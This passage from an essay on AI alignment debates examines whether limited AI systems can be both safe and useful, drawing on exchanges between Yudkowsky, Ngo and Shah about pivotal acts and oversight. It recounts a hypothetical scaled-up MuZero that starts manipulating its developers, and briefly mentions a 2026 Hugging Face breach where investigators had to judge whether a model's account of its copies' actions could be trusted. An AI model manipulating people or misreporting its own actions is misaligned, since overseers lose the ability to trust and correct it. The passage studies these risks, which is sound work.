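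All five designs fail at a pivotal act. Such an act would probably require long answers and fast decisions, change the world enormously, go beyond anything people have done, and include steps that no overseer could judge. The five arguments are partly separate, but they reach the same conclusion largely because critics hold every design to the same very demanding standard.

### Flaws in common

Critics of all five designs sometimes move from "nobody has named an important use for this system" to "there isn't one". The strength of this inference depends on how well people have looked. Suppose we start out thinking that a safe, important use is as likely to exist as not. If a search would find an existing use 80 per cent of the time, a failed search raises the chance that there isn't one to 83 per cent. If it would find one only 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises to just 56 per cent.

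People may also keep quiet about what they find. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind a pivotal act that would be easier to do safely than destroying GPUs, but he didn't name it because it too was politically unacceptable. He also treats "I don't see how to do this" as a statement about his own ignorance, and other people can easily lose that caution when they repeat the objection.

"Useful" can also change its meaning during an argument, as in the shell game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Yudkowsky told Shah that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean any of three things:

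- Very intelligent systems provide a finished method for building a safe superintelligence, which would be powerful enough but would kill people.
- AI helps with literature reviews, which is safe and makes little difference.
- Researchers train systems to translate parts of neural networks into human language, which he had always expected them to try and didn't expect to be enough.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. They show that a system can't perform a pivotal act, call it useless, and leave readers to conclude that it isn't worth building. But a system can be useful without being able to perform a pivotal act, as AlphaFold is.

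The dilemma also seems harder to avoid if capability is a single quantity. Yudkowsky talks of turning up a dial on an AGI, by which he means running a longer search on more chips. Reasoning models have something like this dial, since they can think longer about a hard problem, but turning it up may improve some skills far more than others.

Ngo and Yudkowsky described opposite biases in how people judge whether skills can be separated. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two skills have in common will expect them to be easier to separate than they are. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many subjects, but GPT-3 generalised even more widely than Yudkowsky had predicted in their debate. Ngo answered that people who don't know how skills work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who knew nothing about eyes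 and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. Because of these biases, researchers have to test whether particular skills can be separated.

The dilemma may seem to rule out human experts too, which would be a reason to doubt it. A laboratory that can develop a vaccine against a deadly virus may also be able to make the virus deadlier. People license and inspect the laboratory rather than conclude that it is either useless or too dangerous to allow. Ngo pointed out in comments on Shah's summary that people are general intelligences too, so not every general intelligence can destroy the world. Critics can reply that inspectors are about as clever as the scientists they inspect, which may not be true of people inspecting an AI. Yudkowsky counts human experts as too weak. He told Ngo that a pivotal act needs someone noticeably better than a human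 at designing nanomachines, which was why he wasn't gathering the smartest people alive to do it.

This answer saves the argument, but it means that every human institution is too weak as well. That view is awkward for one of Yudkowsky's own examples, the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which he thought was the best case of governments responding to a danger. The two countries managed this, including setting up a direct line between their leaders, with ordinary human abilities. He doubts that today's governments could do as much, and AI is more profitable than nuclear weapons and easier to spread.

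### What the demand for a task achieves

In all five cases, the objection also usefully makes people who propose a limited system name the job they want done and show that the system can do it under restrictions tight enough to be safe. Yudkowsky expected this to frustrate people, since he would reject hints for proving theorems as not useful enough and nanotechnology as unsafe, and they would go back to speaking in the abstract.

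Shah answered the challenge with examples. An AI could inspect a neural network and give its parts names that people understand, or rewrite the network as a readable program. Another could look for inputs that make an AI behave badly, for developers to use in training or testing. Shah thought that such systems would need a lot of knowledge about how neural networks represent human concepts, but wouldn't need to be general planners.

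Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas himself and guessed that about 5 per cent of them would work. He expected the successes to give people better evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. Shah replied that training on the bad inputs would change the system. By this point they were arguing about how hard it is to align neural networks, a question researchers can investigate, rather than whether a narrow AI could do the tasks.

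The same demand applies to critics. Shah complained that stories of doom rarely explain how developers build the superintelligence or why its goals go wrong. Yudkowsky answered with a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play board games and video games. In his story, developers also train it on text, puzzles and robots. While the developers argue about letting it trade stocks, it begins trying to manipulate people. Shah thought this would plausibly happen eventually, but was less sure that the developers would fail to respond. Yudkowsky expected them to recognise the warning but have no real remedy, while AGI became easier for others to build. After the breach of Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI did recognise a warning and paused some of its work, but it is not yet clear whether it has fixed the underlying problem.

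Yudkowsky often tests modest proposals by asking why people don't start on them now, without AI. He told Shah that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be trying to spend at least 50 million dollars on them. This test is good at exposing jobs that are too small to matter, but it can miss jobs that people would do too slowly without AI. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, AI agents did most of the transcript analysis. Limited AI can already speed up this safety task, though the investigators faced the specific difficulty of judging how far to trust a model's account of what copies of it had done.
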